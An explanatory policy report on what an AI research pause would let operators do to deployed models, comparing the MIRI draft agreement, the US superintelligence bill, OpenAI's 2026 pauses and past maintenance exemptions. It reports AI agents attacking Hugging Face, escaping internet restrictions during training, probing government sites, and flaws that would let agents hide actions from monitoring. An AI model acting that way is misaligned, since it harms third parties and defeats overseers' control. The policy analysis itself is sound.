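# Serving, patching and fine-tuning deployed AI models during a pause on AI research

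## What a research pause freezes and what keeps running

A research pause is a binding or voluntary halt to work that makes AI systems more capable, especially work done by AI systems themselves. Proposals for a pause generally let deployed models, those already available to users when the pause begins, keep running. A maintenance exemption lets operators serve, patch, repair and adapt these models. How much the pause stops depends a good deal on how broad that exemption is.

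An instruction to "stop making AI more capable" does not settle which routine work on a deployed model may continue. In the first week of a pause, the operator of a chat model would ordinarily do roughly five things. It would answer millions of user requests. It would patch a server because somebody had published a flaw in the operating system. It would update a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs, outputs or actions and blocks those that break the rules, because users had found a phrasing that got past it. It would fix a fault in the model's behaviour, such as inventing court cases when lawyers ask for precedents. And it would run fine-tuning jobs for customers, such as an insurer that wants letters sorted into its own categories of claim.

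### What the five activities touch

A model is a file of weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top openly published models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and serving is inference for users. Inference doesn't change the weights, and it needs far less hardware than training. According to Barnett, a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but runs on a cluster of only a few.

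Training changes a model's weights. Any training after the first large run is called post-training. One form is fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of examples or tasks, often for one customer. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout, and generating one is inference. A chip producing rollouts for training therefore does much the same calculation as a chip answering a customer, which will make it harder to enforce a pause by monitoring chips.

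The harness is the software around a model's weights that gives the model instructions, tools and memory, and lets it attempt a task repeatedly. A model is an agent if its harness lets it act through tools over many steps. An operator can rewrite the harness in an afternoon without changing the weights, and the model may be able to do noticeably more afterwards.

The five activities differ in what they change. Serving and ordinary server patches leave the model unchanged. A classifier update usually retrains a different, smaller model. Stopping the model from inventing court cases might take only a new instruction in the harness, or it might require post-training. The insurer's fine-tuning job produces a modified version of the weights for that customer alone.

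Engineers usually measure a training run's size in FLOP, the arithmetic operations performed on a chip. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token of text (a word or piece of a word), and inference takes about two. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. If the insurer's examples come to ten million tokens, fine-tuning the same model on them once takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth as much. The example is invented, but the proportions are not unusual, and they explain why a limit on the size of training runs hardly affects most customers.

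### Three things a pause can freeze

A pause can freeze training above a certain size. Under Barnett's plan, which is similar to a draft agreement from his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states would prohibit training runs above a FLOP threshold, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and check one another's compliance. Such a limit is comparatively easy to verify because large runs need many chips in known places.

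Drafters have to choose whether the threshold applies to the training run or to the AI system. Barnett's plan applies it to the run, so a small fine-tuning job falls below it. The leading American bill applies it to the system. According to The Standard, in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally covers any AI system that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, and during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. That wording would forbid the insurer's tiny fine-tuning job if the underlying model met the threshold.

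A pause can also freeze research on better methods. AI progress comes from computing power, algorithms and data, so a halt that controls only computing power lets the other two keep improving (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If that continued, a run capped at 10²⁵ FLOP one year into the pause would match one that needed between 3 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

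A limit on training size slows this research somewhat but does not stop it. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so they have to go through a bigger test. But Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that for around half of them, developers needed less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. No known detection method would reliably find every cluster that small. Scher deliberately leaves open which research to forbid. That question is awkward for maintenance, because teams that repair models and teams that improve them use many of the same techniques.

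The last activity that a pause might freeze is the use of AI agents to do research, where the rule depends on who does the work. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, without a large training run that a monitor could detect. Companies are already working to automate their own engineers and researchers, though Scher thinks people remain important in the process. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who co-sponsors the American bill, says it bans "AI building AI", as Scripps News reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Claude developer Anthropic, proposed a much milder restriction, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. He still rejects a full pause, as Common Dreams reported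 in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

The table shows how each freeze alone would affect the operator's week. The entries are inferred from the definitions above, not taken from any statute.

| Activity | Freeze on training above a size | Freeze on research into better methods | Freeze on AI agents doing research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving requests | Continues | Continues | Continues, except where a user puts the model to work on AI research |
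| Patching a server | Continues | Continues, unless the patch also brings in a new method of running or training models | Continues; if an agent writes the patch, the rule must separate upkeep from research |
| Updating a safeguard classifier | Continues if the run is small | Continues with known methods | Continues if people design the update; doubtful if agents do |
| Fixing a fault in behaviour | Continues through the harness; through post-training only if the limit applies to each run | Continues with known methods | Continues if people design the fix; doubtful if agents do |
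| Running customers' fine-tuning | Continues if the limit applies to each run; stops if it covers every change to a large model | Continues with known methods | Continues, unless agents design the job or the job trains a model for AI research |

If a pause combines several freezes, the strictest entry in each row applies. Serving is allowed under every freeze, with one reservation. That reservation is serious because the operator can comply with it only if it knows what its customers are using the model for.

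### The case for an exemption

People and firms depend on these models. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users, a figure now more than a year old. Barnett expects the burdens of restraint to become more visible as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life. He concludes that a pause should ideally allow continued inference on existing systems, because this reduces both its material and its political burden. If states cannot trust their means of monitoring chips, he writes, they might as a last resort disconnect the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the machines have no power, which would also forfeit the economic benefit of inference.

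Security is another reason to allow patching during a pause. Attackers will keep working, so unpatched servers will become easier to break into each month, and classifiers that can't be updated will fall behind the people trying to get around them. The worst loss for a pause is probably theft of the weights. Copying a file is easy, and Barnett regards proving that every copy is gone as an unsolved problem, so a thief who got in through an old flaw would have the model for good, outside the pause and any monitoring. Scher doubts that company security can withstand well-resourced state attackers even now. A ban on patching seems unlikely to help anyone who wants the pause to work.

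Public support is another reason to keep existing services running. When Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, presented their bill, Casar told reporters, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." He also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of his hopes for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A sponsor's reassurance doesn't measure how voters would react if the service vanished, but it does show that the politicians most committed to a pause think they have to promise continuity. Barnett, who approaches the issue from arms control and chip monitoring, gives the same advice.

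### The case against a wide one

The trouble is that each of the five activities can also improve the model, or help somebody build a better one.

Serving a model can still advance AI capabilities during a pause, even though it looks like the safest activity because the weights don't change. An operator can let the model work longer on each answer, which Barnett treats as a second route to capability alongside training, one that today's "reasoning" models already use. The operator can also supply a better harness, or store conversations and train a successor on them later. A server patch that happens to double the software's speed frees half the chips for other work. If the safety staff loosen a classifier, users gain access to abilities that the model already had but the operator had withheld.

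Repairs are even harder to judge. Suppose a model gives up halfway through long programming tasks, and the team fixes this with reinforcement learning. The team can honestly call the change a bug fix, but the model is now a better programmer and quite possibly a better AI researcher. Customer fine-tuning raises the same problem. An insurer might teach a model its claim categories, while another customer might use the same service to train it to run machine-learning experiments.

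How much capability would be gained through each of these routes will differ from model to model, so one precaution is to test for it. Scher proposes that outside evaluators examine models during a halt, reasoning that if the rules restrict computing power and research, an unexplained gain suggests that somebody is making forbidden progress. Evaluators would need the deployed model's test results from the start of the pause as a baseline. Scher is cautious about what such tests can prove, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and treats a rise in scores only as grounds for further investigation.

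Barnett would permit inference on existing systems because he assumes they are not "catastrophically dangerous", a phrase he defines broadly. It covers models that can substantially help to develop a dangerous system, and models that somebody could modify until they can. If a model already in public use meets that definition on the day the pause begins, his argument implies that its inference should be monitored, either to look for forbidden work such as AI research or to verify that chips run only approved models. People dispute whether today's best deployed models meet the definition, and there is no agreed way to measure it. The answer affects the width of the exemption more than any preference for leniency or strictness does, because if a model can do AI research, then merely serving it, the least controversial activity on the list, could be a way to break the pause.

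### Whether any law imposes a pause

No binding US law imposed a pause on AI research as of early December 2026. The closest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, which Sanders introduced in the Senate on 23 September and Casar introduced in the House a day later. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has its rules and model reviews in place, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Both versions went to committee. The bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders now intends to revive it when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat'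 and 'national emergency'*.

The bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. That is consistent with Casar's promise about ChatGPT, but the promise is weaker than it sounds. If the pause forbids anyone to modify or fine-tune a covered system, as The Standard reports, people could keep using a large model, but its operator could no longer retrain it to stop inventing court cases. Whether "modify" would also cover a new instruction in the harness depends on how the law defines a system.

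Other measures under discussion would regulate AI without pausing research. Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI firms and a government power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That power would apply to particular models rather than to research in general. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also uses a figure of 10²⁵ FLOP, but uses it to identify general-purpose models whose developers have extra assessment and reporting duties. The halts that have taken place were voluntary and partial. When OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, work on its customer-facing products continued throughout, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

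## What recent pauses and draft agreements allow for deployed models

No government has yet had to rule on which repairs a research pause permits. The evidence so far is a few draft texts and the record of companies that stopped some of their own work in the summer and autumn of 2026. One draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets numerical limits on what developers may still do to an existing model. Barnett is one of its four authors. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people go on using the AI they have. They concede that the political will for this does not exist, and they call their figures guesses that need more study. Whether the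 draft would allow an ordinary repair depends on a few definitions.

### Which changes count as training

Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters (its weights). This includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no minimum size and no exception for the purpose of the work. If the operator of a chat model retrains it to stop inventing court cases, that counts as a training run, and so does the insurer's small job.

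The draft also widens the usual meaning of post-training to cover any training of a model created before the agreement. Otherwise, a developer could train a pre-pause model on trillions more tokens of general text and claim the looser limit that applies to new models. The wider definition also covers more innocent work, such as updating a deployed model with a year of news, even if the method is the same as in the original run.

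Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³. A run above 10²² FLOP but below these limits needs a report and an approval, while a smaller run needs no approval. For the earlier example of a model with 100 billion weights, 10²² FLOP is enough for one pass through about 17 billion tokens, and 10²³ for about 170 billion. The insurer's ten million tokens are far below both figures. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so the same chips would reach 10²³ in a little over ten weeks.

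Most fine-tuning by customers and most small repairs would therefore continue without permission. However, the limits apply to each training run separately, which leaves open how to treat a long series of small runs.

### Why existing models get a lower limit

The post-training limit is a tenth of the general limit. In their commentary on Article IV, Scher and colleagues explain that many models from before the agreement will have taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They counted 50 to 100 such models in mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so the coalition could not realistically stop people from using them, but it could prevent heavy modification because that needs a lot of chips.

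This is an argument about what inspectors can enforce. It does not show that a run of 9 × 10²² FLOP is safe, and the commentary contains no calculation that supports 10²³ over another number. The argument also doesn't fit closed models very well, because a government could order OpenAI to switch off ChatGPT, whose weights sit on machines that the company controls or rents. The draft still has one rule for open and closed models. It also leaves closed services running to keep the benefits of existing AI, on the view that a more permissive agreement strikes a better balance between burden and risk.

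The draft agreement describes limits on what a model can do as preferable, but it limits computing power instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. It also acknowledges a weakness that matters a good deal for maintenance. If somebody discovers a much more efficient way to use fine-tuning or inference, existing models could improve a lot while every run stays below the limits. The draft therefore restricts research as well, to make such a discovery less likely.

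The ban's wording is also broader than its stated aim. According to the commentary, the 10²³ limit is meant for models that predate the agreement, but Article IV applies it to all post-training. A developer could lawfully train a new model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP in one run but not then fine-tune it with another 2 × 10²³, even though the total would be only 10²⁴. Anyone adapting the text should decide whether they want that result.

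### How an operator would get approval

Suppose the operator needs 30 billion tokens of further training to stop its model from inventing court cases. For a model with 100 billion weights, that takes about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the monitoring threshold. Before starting, the operator would have to report the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that administers the agreement, and hand over all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. The agency's staff would get supervised access to the data. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing, and either could demand changes. They would also check that the code uses only techniques on the agency's approved list.

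The agency could monitor the run, ask for copies of the model saved during the run and at the end, and order a halt if it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour. To protect the operator, inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building, and the agency must log access and guard against copying, because training data can include medical records or trade secrets. Even so, an American company would be showing its users' legal queries to officials who work for a coalition that China helps to run.

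Article IV sets no deadline for a decision. For a fault that misleads users every day, the wait could matter more than the 10²² FLOP threshold. An operator in a hurry would probably try a new instruction in the harness, or shrink the training job to get below the threshold. Neither is necessarily bad, but the fastest repair may not be the best one.

Under Article IV, the agency is to approve in advance "a set of small modifications" to the training procedure, which the operator may make during an approved run and must report as it makes them. Although the phrase may look like a maintenance exemption, it gives nobody standing permission to patch a released model. Drafters could write a similar list for released models without much difficulty, naming the kinds of repair that need only a notice.

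The agency may authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe, but either the United States or China can veto them. An exception may allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that the agency will approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Repairing a deployed model is not on the list, so an operator would have to argue that it belongs among the other safe activities. The text on exceptions also omits the separate post-training limit. For example, if a medical company wanted to give an existing model 5 × 10²³ FLOP of further training, the run would fall within the range where an exception can create a presumption of approval, but it would also exceed the post-training limit. The exception probably overrides the limit, but the text should make this explicit.

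Under Article II, the coalition must assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, so an operator could not defend an oversized run by showing that it was a bug fix. The director-general can change the limits immediately if delay would create a security risk, which means a repair that was lawful one day might need approval the next. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China agree to keep it.

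### Serving under the MIRI draft

Serving and ordinary server patches change no weights, so neither counts as a training run. Scher and colleagues list running old models as a permitted use of a monitored data centre. Their definition of the methods used to create frontier models (those near the leading edge) also excludes anything that does not change a trained model's parameters, and they give prompting as an example. Under that wording, an operator could rewrite the whole harness, give the model new tools and let it make many more attempts at each task without training it or using any method the definition covers. This is a large gap, given their concern about capability gains from other sources.

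The draft does regulate the hardware that serving depends on. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips into a declared facility, where inspectors could check what the chips are doing. The owner could leave a large data centre where it is and keep the chips as private property. A firm with a smaller cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

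Routine data centre maintenance would become slower. The agency must receive 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, even within one country, and must approve it. A broken chip counts as a working one until the agency has certified its destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from it without authorisation. An operator can make an emergency transfer for safety or security reasons and report it as soon as practicable. Whether an outage counts as an emergency is a minor question, but it would come up within the first month. An operator serving hundreds of millions of people replaces failed chips all the time, so it would presumably keep spares on site and schedule its larger deliveries.

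Inspectors would first determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect this to require continuing physical access until engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips.

Like Barnett's own plan, the draft assumes that the pause begins before anybody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues, writing in 2025, accept that if the pause comes too late, the agreement would have to control inference too. They describe those controls as more invasive and leave them out of the present framework. By August 2026, OpenAI had found preliminary evidence that one of its coming models might reach its own "Critical" level for cyberattack. This does not prove that a catastrophically dangerous model has been trained, but it makes the MIRI draft's assumption harder to defend.

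### How the American bill differs

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is stricter than the MIRI draft about small changes to the largest models. Its House version would forbid the insurer's fine-tuning job on a covered system, but the MIRI draft would allow it without a report.

For somewhat smaller models, the MIRI draft appears to be the stricter of the two. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight models. Both fall below the bill's general threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so its pause on modifying covered systems would seem not to apply to them until further training pushed them over it. The MIRI draft would cap each further training run on either model at 10²³ FLOP.

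The MIRI draft's limit on each run restricts maintenance less than the bill's limit on the system, because a fix to a large model is usually small compared with the model. The draft also allows small changes that make a large model noticeably more capable, which the bill would block along with all other changes to the model.

### What OpenAI stopped in the summer

The companies' pauses were much narrower than either text. OpenAI's began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Forlini reported that it was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI described what it had done in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post published on 18 August 2026.

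Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. So the company did halt some inference, but this was inference for research.

OpenAI's two-week pause in training applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold on 18 August, but smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead so staff could collect evidence about the models' behaviour. Many jobs involving Astra, the upcoming model that may be rated "Critical", were waiting for more secure computing environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to those environments first.

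None of this concerned models that customers were already using, and the post contains no rule on repairs to released models or on customers' fine-tuning. Forlini's report that customer-facing work continued is better evidence on serving. One of the new safeguards could still apply to maintenance. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one it calls Sol. The rule applies whether or not the model is on sale, so engineers who used reinforcement learning with tools to repair a released model of that level would have to monitor the work.

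Anthropic said publicly on 14 August that its most capable models would not need a pause if its safeguards were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But it announced a partial pause of its own on 31 August.

### The September halt and paying customers

OpenAI's next pause sounded as if it might affect the public. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run and later decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. A paying ChatGPT customer who asks it to search the web is using inference with tools, so the pause, read literally, could cover that person. OpenAI's announcement did not distinguish between its own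 use of the models and its customers' use.

OpenAI's pause almost certainly did not affect paying customers. In describing how the pause ended, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If it had also switched off a feature for millions of subscribers, it would have had more to announce. OpenAI's 23 October post on its new defences, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, also distinguishes research settings from those in which customers use released models. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) likewise describes the changes as affecting research environments. This is good evidence, but it is not a statement from OpenAI that every customer service kept running.

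OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). IANS reported that the company does not intend to resume training the model involved in the incident. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, which would date its start to 20 September, the day of the incident. But OpenAI decided on the wider pause only afterwards, and Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) places the halt hours after a separate disclosure on 25 September. The broad pause may therefore have lasted about a week.

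Security work continued during the halt and used the kind of activity that OpenAI had paused. The company had made further attacks on its own system a condition for restarting, and it assigned teams of AI agents, using its strongest models, to try to break out of the restricted environments. The agents found flaws in open-source software and in OpenAI's own configuration. These findings led to patches and tighter network rules, which the company says allowed training to restart. At least some of the testing must have taken place before 1 October. The pause on tool use by the most capable models therefore had an unstated exception for testing the pause's own safeguards.

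Outsiders benefited from that exception. According to The Straits Times, the agents found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used in much web software, to run their own code on other people's machines. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anybody knew it was a security problem, but they did not issue a new version until OpenAI reported it. A rule prohibiting tool use by strong models would have stopped the search that led to this patch. It would also have stopped agents highly skilled at breaking into computers from practising, a risk that presumably explains why OpenAI kept the work inside closed environments.

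Less is known about repairs to the services customers use. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The Straits Times gives no date for the patches, so they are not evidence that OpenAI was repairing live systems during the halt.

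OpenAI chose when each pause began, what it covered and when the safeguards were good enough to end it. Exame notes that the company itself made the judgement to restart. OpenAI could also interpret a phrase like "inference with tool-use" as it went along, because it had written the phrase and nobody else was enforcing it. A statute using that phrase would need to state whether it covers use by the developer, by customers or both. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to need more pauses. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate pauses, according to Forlini.

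The table sets the texts and pauses side by side. "Silent" means that the published terms described above contain no rule on the activity.

| Source | Serving | Patches and repairs | Fine-tuning | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues | Continues; inspectors monitor clusters larger than 16 H100 chips | Ordinary server patches fall outside the definition of training; repairs that change weights follow the limits on fine-tuning | For models older than the agreement: free below 10²² FLOP per run, approval needed above that, banned above 10²³ unless a carve-out applies | The technical agency, with US and Chinese inspectors approving each monitored run |
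| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, House version as reported | People could keep using existing models | No retraining of covered systems; the effect on harness changes depends on how the law defines a system | Forbidden for covered systems, generally those that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP | Congress sets the terms; the pause lasts until a new federal regulator has its rules and reviews in place |
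| OpenAI's summer pause, OpenAI | Continued, on press evidence | Silent on released models | Silent | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September halt, IANS and The Tribune | Very probably continued; silent on customers | Security patches to research systems continued; silent on repairs to released models | Silent on customers' jobs, though "all other training" of the most capable models stopped | OpenAI |

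## What happened to maintenance exemptions in earlier freezes

OpenAI could interpret its own pause as it went along, but governments that froze something in the past usually had to write down what could continue, and then argue about it. Four of those arguments are relevant to AI, and they concern old American power plants, the battleships that five navies kept after 1922, nuclear warheads after the United States stopped testing them, and risky virus research. Most were about whether a repair had also made the old equipment more powerful or more polluting. An AI regulator would face the same kind of dispute the first time an operator retrained a chatbot and described the change as a bug fix.

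### Power plants and "routine" repair

Since 1970 the US Clean Air Act has held new plants to stricter pollution standards than old ones. Congress spared existing plants because pollution controls cost less to build in than to add later, but an old plant comes under the standards for new ones once its owner modifies it. The Act defines a modification as "any physical change", or any change in how the plant operates, that increases its pollution. As the Seventh Circuit noted in *Wisconsin Electric Power Company v. Reilly* (1990), that definition could cover replacing leaky pipes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore exempted maintenance, repair and replacement "which the Administrator determines to be routine for a source category". It also exempted longer operating hours, and extra output that needed no capital spending.

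The case concerned Port Washington, a coal-fired plant in Wisconsin whose five units dated from 1935 to 1950. Each could originally produce 80 megawatts. By 1988 four of them could produce only 45, 65, 75 and 55 megawatts, and the Wisconsin Electric Power Company (WEPCO) had shut the fifth because it feared a cracked steam drum would burst. The company planned to replace air heaters and 60-foot steam drums over four years, closing each unit for nine months. The plant could then run until 2010 instead of retiring in stages between 1992 and 1999.

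Don Clay, then acting head of the EPA's air office, gave the agency's answer in *Physical Change at a Major Stationary Source* (1988). He weighed the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work and concluded that it did not look routine. He put the cost at $87.5 million, which in annual terms was about 15% of the cost of a new plant of the same size. (The court later used an earlier company figure of at least $70.5 million.) WEPCO had weakened its own case by telling state regulators that its application left out repetitive maintenance and that the listed work would normally happen only once or twice in a unit's life.

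In court, WEPCO argued that replacing a part with a similar one does not change a plant and only lets it run as it did before. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument, reasoning that if replacing major systems did not count as a change, old plants could enjoy "indefinite immunity" from the standards. The court upheld the EPA's finding that the work was not routine, but vacated another part of the agency's decision and sent it back.

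WEPCO also said that it was only restoring the 80 megawatts each unit once had. Clay called the original design capacity irrelevant because the rules compared pollution after the work with the plant's recent emissions. WEPCO still got the baseline changed for two units under one of the two pollution programmes, which was based on each unit's maximum hourly emissions. The EPA had started from the company's 1987 figures, but new tests by WEPCO showed that these two units could still reach their design capacity. The EPA accepted that the work would not increase their hourly emissions, so that programme's standards would not apply to them. It refused to change the figures for two other units because WEPCO had not followed the test protocol.

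An AI company could try the same thing by inflating its model's capability baseline, the test results recorded when the pause begins. It could allow extra attempts at each question and use a better harness. A higher baseline would leave more room for later "repairs". Whoever writes the rule should set the test conditions before anyone runs the tests.

Judging each job separately left plant owners unsure what they could do. *When Power Plant Repairs Go Too Far*, published on projectfinance.law, says many utilities were surprised when the EPA brought cases against several coal plants in 1999 and 2000. That is a law firm's account, and the utilities had been able to read Clay's five factors for a decade. Still, the factors were hard to plan around because they had no weights.

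In 2003 the EPA tried a number instead. Under the new rule, replacing a component would automatically count as routine if it met four conditions:

- the new component was identical to the old one or did the same job;
- it cost no more than 20% of the replacement value of the process unit;
- it left the unit's basic design parameters alone;
- the unit stayed within its legally enforceable emission limits.

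An owner who met the conditions could increase pollution without a review. Port Washington, the standard example of non-routine work, might well have qualified, though this is a rough inference because Clay compared annual costs while the rule counted capital costs. If it would have qualified, the threshold was probably too high.

In *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Non-attainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2005), the EPA kept the rule after opponents asked it to reconsider. A court had already suspended the rule, and it never took effect. The D.C. Circuit struck it down in *New York v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The judges reasoned that Congress had written "any physical change" and limited those words only by requiring an increase in pollution, so the EPA could not add a second limit based on cost. The EPA could overlook trivial changes, as agencies generally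 can, but it had not tried to defend the 20% rule on that ground. The Department of Justice unsuccessfully asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision.

The old factors therefore remained in use. The Iowa DNR, a state regulator, notes in its guidance that no regulation defines "routine" and that the later court decisions all trace back to the WEPCO case. After another ruling for the EPA, Jaffe (2012) observed that lawyers were still disputing what "routine" should be measured against. The choice matters because a repair done once in each boiler's life is rare at any one plant but happens every year across an industry with hundreds of boilers.

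This ambiguity would be worse for AI. AI companies retrain their models all the time, often with reinforcement learning, so a rule that exempted whatever is routine in the industry would exempt much of the work a pause is meant to stop. A regulator could also learn little from the frequency and cost of a change as quick and cheap as a new harness.

The comparison also fails because weights do not wear out. A boiler loses capacity as it ages and needs new parts to restore it. A file of weights, run in the same way, will work as well in ten years as it does today, although attackers will find new methods and some of the facts the model learned will go out of date. An operator who claims to be restoring lost performance would have to show what caused the loss, perhaps a bad update or a fault in the serving software. The EPA could at least measure emissions in kilograms per hour, but there is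 no agreed unit for what a model can do.

### Battleships and the 3,000-ton allowance

The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty to limit their navies in February 1922, at the Washington *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). It named the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that each power could keep. Article II required the United States, Britain and Japan to dispose of all their other capital ships, finished or under construction, apart from a few stated exceptions (official British text, FCDO, 1924). Britain, for instance, could build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each.

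Such a list is worth copying because it tied the exemption to particular ships, so no government could bring in a new vessel by describing it as an old one. An AI pause could make a similar list by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of each deployed model's weights, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

The powers agreed not to build replacements for ten years, with a few exceptions. According to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018), they could meanwhile rebuild the ships they had kept, but only to protect them better against air and submarine attack, and could add no more than 3,000 tons to each ship. That limit was a little under 9% of the tonnage of the largest replacement battleship the treaty permitted.

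This wording limits the exemption by both purpose and weight, and each limit closes a loophole the other would leave. With only the 3,000-ton limit, a navy could have added heavier guns, and with only the stated purpose of defending ships against submarines, it could have justified something close to a new ship. Tonnage was also a good choice of unit because the treaty already limited fleets by displacement, the weight of water that a ship pushes aside, so the other governments were already tracking it.

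The treaty's exemption still had gaps. A thicker deck that keeps out a bomb will also keep out a shell falling steeply from a distant battleship, so an improvement made for a permitted purpose could also help in the gun battles the treaty was about. Some alterations, such as adjusting guns to fire farther, add hardly any weight, so the tonnage limit would not prevent them and only the purpose clause could. The allowance also applied to each ship separately, so a navy that used all of it on fifteen ships would add 45,000 tons, more than the weight of one new battleship. The limit on each training run in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement has the same weakness, to a greater degree, because an operator can start a new run the next day.

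An inspector can partly tell the purpose of a naval rebuild by looking at the ship. A bulge along the hull to absorb a torpedo does not look like a gun turret, and a battleship in dock for many months is hard to hide. By contrast, if an operator trains a model to resist manipulation and to write better code, billions of numbers shift slightly, and an inspector cannot identify the ones that serve defence. The inspector has to infer the purpose from the training data, the scoring method and the results, and can learn very little about it from the finished file alone.

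### Warheads and the new fuze

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 but kept its warheads, and engineers have since replaced ageing parts in what the government calls life-extension programmes. The moratorium needed no maintenance exemption because it banned only the explosions. The limit on improving the weapons came from policy statements, several of which Kristensen (2016) collected in *Nuclear Modernization, Enhanced Military Capabilities, and Strategic Stability*. President Barack Obama ruled out "new military missions or new capabilities" for nuclear weapons. In March 2016 Admiral Cecil Haney, who led US Strategic Command, said, "We seek no new military capabilities in our nuclear forces."

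A year later, three critics, Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017), argued in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* that a life-extension programme had produced that. The programme refurbished the W76, a warhead carried by missiles on American submarines, and gave it a new fuze, the device that controls when it explodes. They estimated that the fuze and related technology had roughly tripled the killing power of existing US ballistic missiles. They wrote that the government had presented the work to the public as a matter of reliability and safety.

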